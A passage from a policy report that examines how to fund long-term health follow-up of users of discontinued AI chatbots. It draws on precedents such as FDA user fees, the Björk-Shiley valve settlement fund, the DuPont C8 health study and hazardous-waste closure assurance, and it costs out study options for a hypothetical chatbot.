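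The FDA could not always use fees from drug companies to monitor drugs after approval. At a workshop reported in the National Academies' *Challenges for the FDA* (2007), Jane Henney, a former head of the agency, said that the first two fee laws had paid only for reviewing drugs before approval. Rofecoxib went on sale in 1999 under that restriction. A third law set aside $71 million for drug safety in 2002, but Congress took back much of it and moved the rest elsewhere. A law that creates an AI levy should reserve part of the money for follow-up, or it will all be spent on the more urgent work of reviewing new systems.

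Critics have argued, as the National Academies also report, that depending so heavily on industry fees damages any regulator's reputation, and some FDA staff were uncomfortable with it. The Congressional Research Service's *The Prescription Drug User Fee Act* (2008) notes that the question of conflicts of interest returns each time Congress renews the fees. As safeguards, the FDA pools the fees, so no company pays for the review of its own drug, and it may collect them only if it also spends a minimum of public money on the programme. But the companies as a group still have influence, since the fees lapse unless Congress renews them every five years. For that reason, a levy for AI follow-up should have no expiry date.

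### A court settlement pays

#### The heart-valve fund

Pfizer, Shiley's parent company, settled a class action over the Björk-Shiley valve in 1992 for between $165 million and $215 million. It planned to pay from insurance and from the $230 million it had received for most of Shiley's assets, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Settlement OKd in Shiley Heart Valve Lawsuit*. If Shiley had been an independent company that sold its business and closed, the patients might have had no company left to sue.

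More than half of the money went to patients and their spouses in cash. The remaining $75 million went into a fund for research on detecting cracked valves, for testing patients and for replacement surgery. The money could never go back to Pfizer, so the company had nothing to gain from slow spending.

The fund in *Bowling, et al, v. Pfizer Inc, et al* had enough money but achieved little of its purpose. The 2015 order of the US District Court for the Southern District of Ohio records that the last study of an imaging method, in 2014, found that the method could not detect a fractured valve. Over 23 years the fund had paid only about $1.3 million towards surgery, and $18.6 million remained. The judge let the trustee pay $17 million to surviving patients and their spouses and keep $1.6 million for future claims and running costs.

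One patient, Gerard Batts, supported the payout but complained that the lawyers and the panel supervising the fund had gained most from it. He pointed out that the panel had received $50,000 from the fund to write a paper summarising its own work. He also wanted money to monitor the remaining patients in case fractures became more common, but the court kept to the $1.6 million the lawyers had agreed. A follow-up fund should publish each year how much it spends on research, patients and its own administration.

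The fund has at least kept its list of patients up to date. In 2015 the administrator posted 9,244 notices, some to people whose valves were more than 30 years old. The post office returned 602 American and Canadian notices without a new address, and the administrator traced 482 of the addressees. Patients have a good reason to stay on the list because the fund sends them money. In 2022 the trustee passed the remaining money to a health foundation, which will manage it under the court's supervision until 2032 (US District Court for the Southern District of Ohio's *Bowling, et al, v. Pfizer Inc, et al* (2023)).

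#### The C8 study

DuPont used a chemical called C8, or PFOA, at a plant in West Virginia, and it contaminated the drinking water of six nearby water districts. The company settled a class action in 2004 for $107 million. *The C8 Health Project* (Frisbee, Brooks and colleagues, 2009) describes how $70 million of that funded a health study. The two sides agreed to pay people for taking part instead of simply sending them cheques. Each participant received $150 for filling in a health questionnaire and $250 for giving a blood sample, and 69,030 people took part in 13 months.

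DuPont paid for the study but did not run it. A new company, Brookmar, collected the data under the court's supervision, and three independent epidemiologists decided whether C8 was probably linked to any disease. When a second laboratory found that the main one's early results were about 30% off, the project had enough money to retest some 25,000 stored samples.

The panel found probable links between C8 and six diseases, including kidney and testicular cancer. DuPont had agreed not to dispute in later lawsuits that C8 could cause any disease the panel linked to it. Taft's *Settlement in Principle Announced in DuPont C-8 Personal Injury Litigation* reports that in 2017 DuPont announced a $670.7 million settlement of injury claims, on top of more than $350 million paid or promised under the 2004 agreement. The findings of an honest study can therefore cost a company far more than the study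 itself, and few companies would agree to one without pressure from a court or regulator.

The main disadvantage of settlements is that they come late and depend on what the parties agree to. By 2004, evidence of the contamination had been building up for about 20 years. The dispute began with a farming family that had lost almost 300 cattle, and their case ended in a confidential settlement in 2001 that produced no public study. The lawsuits over GPT-4o could end with or without a public study. If OpenAI settles, the plaintiffs' lawyers could ask for a study of former users as well as compensation for their clients.

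### The company sets money aside

Operators of American hazardous-waste sites that close with waste still in the ground must monitor the groundwater for at least 30 years, according to *Hazardous Waste* by GAO, Congress's audit office. They have to show in advance that they can pay. They can put money in a trust fund, buy insurance, or get a bank or bonding company to guarantee the cost. They can also pass a financial test or have a related company, such as their parent, promise to pay, and in those two cases nobody sets money aside.

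Promises of this kind have a poor record. *Significant Data Quality Deficiencies Impede EPA's Ability to Ensure Companies Can Pay* (2016), a report by the inspector general of the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), examined them. Companies were using such promises to cover an estimated $9.1 billion of clean-up and closure costs, and the EPA's data showed no guarantee or an insufficient one for $6.1 billion of that. The EPA disputed the estimate but could not supply a better one, and its managers thought some of the missing documents were in state or regional offices.

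The EPA Office of Inspector General's *Self-Insurance for Companies With Multiple Cleanup Liabilities Presents Financial and Environmental Risks* (2017) adds that most of the rules did not require companies to disclose all their environmental liabilities, so a company could rely on the same assets to cover sites in several regions without any one office noticing. Some other federal agencies refuse self-insurance. An AI authority should also accept only money, insurance or a bank's guarantee, because an AI company that looks rich one year may not exist three years later.

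Setting money aside also doesn't ensure that anyone does the monitoring. Mitchell Williams' *Closed Hazardous Waste Units* describes a later inspector general's report that found the EPA did not consistently monitor sites closed with waste in place. The custodian of a follow-up fund should therefore have a duty to spend it according to a published schedule.

### Taxpayers pay

Taxpayers have funded most of the long-term research on people exposed to DES before birth, through the US National Cancer Institute. Charging the manufacturers would have been hard because many companies had sold the drug and most daughters couldn't find out whose pills their mothers had taken. In 1980 California's highest court let such women sue the main manufacturers together and divided the damages according to each company's share of the market. Chatbot users could have a similar problem if they used several products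 and couldn't tell which one harmed them.

Public money gives researchers the most independence, because no company can threaten to stop paying. It also made decades of follow-up possible. But it can be slow and uncertain, and Congress had to order in 1992 that work on the DES daughters continue.

The strongest objection to public funding is that it relieves the company that caused the exposure of the cost. If providers knew that taxpayers would pay for follow-up, they would have less reason to make their products safe, and people who never used a chatbot would subsidise those who profited from it. Charging the company without letting it control the research largely answers this objection. A public body can pay for the study at once and collect the cost afterwards. Australia does something similar for its joint replacement registry, which received an extra A$1.25 million from the government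 in 2023–24 that is being recovered from implant sellers over the following four years. This protects researchers from late payment, but the public still loses money if the company goes bankrupt before the bill arrives.

### When the company closes

Under US device surveillance rules, a buyer generally inherits a manufacturer's unfinished study, and a manufacturer that closes must tell the FDA what will happen to the study and its records. AI companies that closed in recent years had no comparable duty, and outcomes for their users varied widely.

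- **Babylon Health**, a British company known for its AI symptom checker, collapsed in August 2023. Its American business shut down. Another company, eMed, bought the British part for £500,000 and kept its National Health Service practice open, so its patients still had a doctor.
- **Embodied** made Moxie, a $799 robot companion for young children. In December 2024 it announced that it was closing after an investor pulled out. The robots relied on the company's servers and most buyers could not get a refund. Embodied gave parents a letter to help them explain the loss to their children, and software released later let technically skilled owners keep their robots running.
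- **New Computer** closed its companion app Dot in October 2025, after giving users about a month to download their data. The company had claimed hundreds of thousands of users, but an outside estimate put iPhone downloads at about 24,500.

Nobody had a duty to check later on the users of Babylon, Embodied or Dot. Babylon's British patients did best because they were also patients of a public health service, whose records and funding did not depend on the company. Embodied's customers lost the product almost at once, and there was no money left to help them. Dot's users could save their conversations, but an authority planning a follow-up study would not have known how many people to budget for.

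Bankruptcy makes follow-up harder still. A bankruptcy trustee may be able to sell user records, within limits set by the company's privacy policy and the court. Anyone seeking money to study former users competes with lenders, suppliers and staff for what is left. GAO's *Hazardous Waste* (1986) examined a similar problem, hazardous-waste operators who had escaped closure costs through bankruptcy. The EPA's inspector general warns that by the time a company files for bankruptcy, it can be too late to recover the money.

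The provider should transfer money and records to the custodian while it is still solvent. It could send an updated, encrypted copy of its contact list and version history every three months, which the custodian could open only if the provider closed. The money for follow-up should be in a trust that creditors cannot reach. If the provider sold the chatbot, the buyer would take over both the users and the duty to follow them up.

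### What it would cost to follow the invented chatbot's users

The C8 study gives a rough idea of what monitoring costs. If the whole $70 million was spent on the project, it cost about $1,014 for each of the 69,030 participants. Up to $400 of that went to the participant, leaving at least $614 for everything else. At the same rate, following 100,000 people would cost about $101.4 million.

If the provider had collected the money from all one million regular users in equal monthly amounts over the two years of sale, each would have paid about $101, or $4.23 a month.

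| Plan | Total | Per regular user | Per user per month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 people at the full C8 cost | $101.4 million | $101 | $4.23 |
| 100,000 people, without paying participants | $61.4 million | $61 | $2.56 |
| 10,000 people at the full C8 cost | $10.1 million | $10 | $0.42 |
| Contact details only, for 100,000 people over five years | $7.5 million | $7.50 | $0.31 |

The last row uses what Medic Alert charged Shiley in about 1990 ($25 per patient, then $10 a year). None of the figures are adjusted for inflation. American prices have risen by roughly two-thirds since the C8 study, so its full cost would now be closer to $170 per chatbot user.

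The calculation also treats every regular user as a customer for the full two years, although some would have joined late or left early, and it ignores interest on the money. It counts the comparison group among the 100,000 people. It assumes that the two studies would cost about the same per person, although C8 participants gave blood samples and the chatbot's users would not. On the other hand, the C8 project questioned people once, and the chatbot's custodian would contact them at least eight times. Emailing questionnaires is cheap, but tracing people who stop answering is expensive. The C8 figure also leaves out the separate research by the panel of epidemiologists.

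The custodian could start with a study of 10,000 people and expand it if there was a signal. A study of 100,000 people, split evenly between former users and others, would have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in a common illness from 1% to just under 1.2%. With 10,000 people, the rate would have to reach about 1.6% for the same chance of detection.

Health records could make a larger study much cheaper. Britain's joint registry spent £3.95 million in 2024–25, according to HQIP's *Trustees' Report and Accounts 2024-25* (2025), and received data on about 264,000 new operations. That is about £15 per new operation, or under £1 for each of the 4.5 million operations in its database. The registry is cheap because hospitals enter the data and the outcome is easy to record. A custodian linking chatbot users to health records would have to build those connections first, and would learn nothing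 about distress that never reached a doctor.

### Can AI companies afford it?

A large company could easily pay for the study. The $101.4 million cost comes to about 14 cents for each of ChatGPT's 700 million weekly users in August 2025.

The invented chatbot's provider probably couldn't pay for these studies. If one regular user in 20 paid $10 a month for the full two years and the rest used the chatbot free, the provider would have taken in $12 million. The study of 100,000 people would cost more than eight times that, and even the study of 10,000 would take most of it. Requiring companies to pay the full cost would in practice prevent small ones from offering companion chatbots to large numbers of free users. Some people would welcome that restriction, but it would leave the market to a few large companies whose products are not necessarily safer.

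A levy on the whole sector would spread the cost. If companion chatbots had a total of 50 million regular users, an annual charge of $1 per user would raise $50 million a year, enough to fund a study of 100,000 people about every two years. The rate might be lower, since only some withdrawn chatbots would need a large study.

Small companies tend to object even to modest charges. Casus Consulting's *UK MHRA to Implement Annual Medical Device Registration Fees Starting April 2026* reports that manufacturers called the UK device regulator's proposed fee disproportionate, though it was only £210 a year for each type of device, to fund monitoring after sale. US device fees are more generous to small businesses, which pay a quarter of the standard fee for most applications. For AI, a charge per user would be fairer than a discount based on company size, because a company with five employees can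 have a million users.

#### When one company's product runs on another's model

The chatbot's provider should be responsible for follow-up, even though another company supplied the model, because the provider chose the chatbot's personality, audience and safety filters and has the users' addresses. The supplier should preserve and test the model, and share the cost of any study that traces the harm to the model itself. Under the EU's Product Liability Directive, the maker of a defective component can likewise be liable alongside the maker of the finished product.

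The simplest way to collect the levy would be through the supplier's bills. The supplier already charges its business customers for their use of the model, so it could add the levy and pass it on to the authority each month. Small providers would have no separate paperwork, and the authority would not have to find them or chase them for payment after they closed. Customers would have to declare what their product was for, because the rate for a tax assistant shouldn't be the same as for an AI companion for teenagers. Australian law already allows different rates for different kinds of joint implant, including zero. Some companies would misdescribe their product to pay less, so the authority would need to check a sample of the declarations.

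An organisation that uses an AI system to make decisions about people, such as a benefits office, should pay to reopen those decisions, since the vendor may no longer exist. It can recover some of the cost if the purchase contract requires the vendor to buy insurance that continues after the system is withdrawn.

#### Developers who give their models away

A developer who releases a model's weights for free has no revenue from the model, no billing records and no list of users. Basing the levy on downloads would penalize developers for popularity without reflecting how many people were exposed. The levy should instead apply to any business that offers the public a product running on the weights. A company that releases weights to promote its paid services could pay a levy on the revenue from those services.

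No one could collect money for people who run a free model on their own computers. If the model later proved dangerous, taxpayers or the sector-wide levy would have to pay for a study, and the researchers would have to advertise for participants because there would be no list of users.

### A payment plan for the invented chatbot

The provider should pay $10 into a trust for each regular user who joins. If 500,000 users joined in the first year and the company then failed, the custodian would have $5 million. After two years at that rate, it would have $10 million, enough for the reporting channel, the contact list and a modest cohort, probably of fewer than 10,000 people at current prices.

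If the cohort or the reports showed signs of serious harm, the sector-wide levy would pay for a larger study. A public body would advance the money so that work could begin immediately, then bill the provider if it still existed and could pay. An authority with no financial interest in the result would choose the researchers.

Any money left when follow-up ends should go to studying another discontinued system. If it went back to the provider, the provider would profit when the custodian searched less thoroughly for harm. If it were divided among a million users, each would get a few dollars at most.
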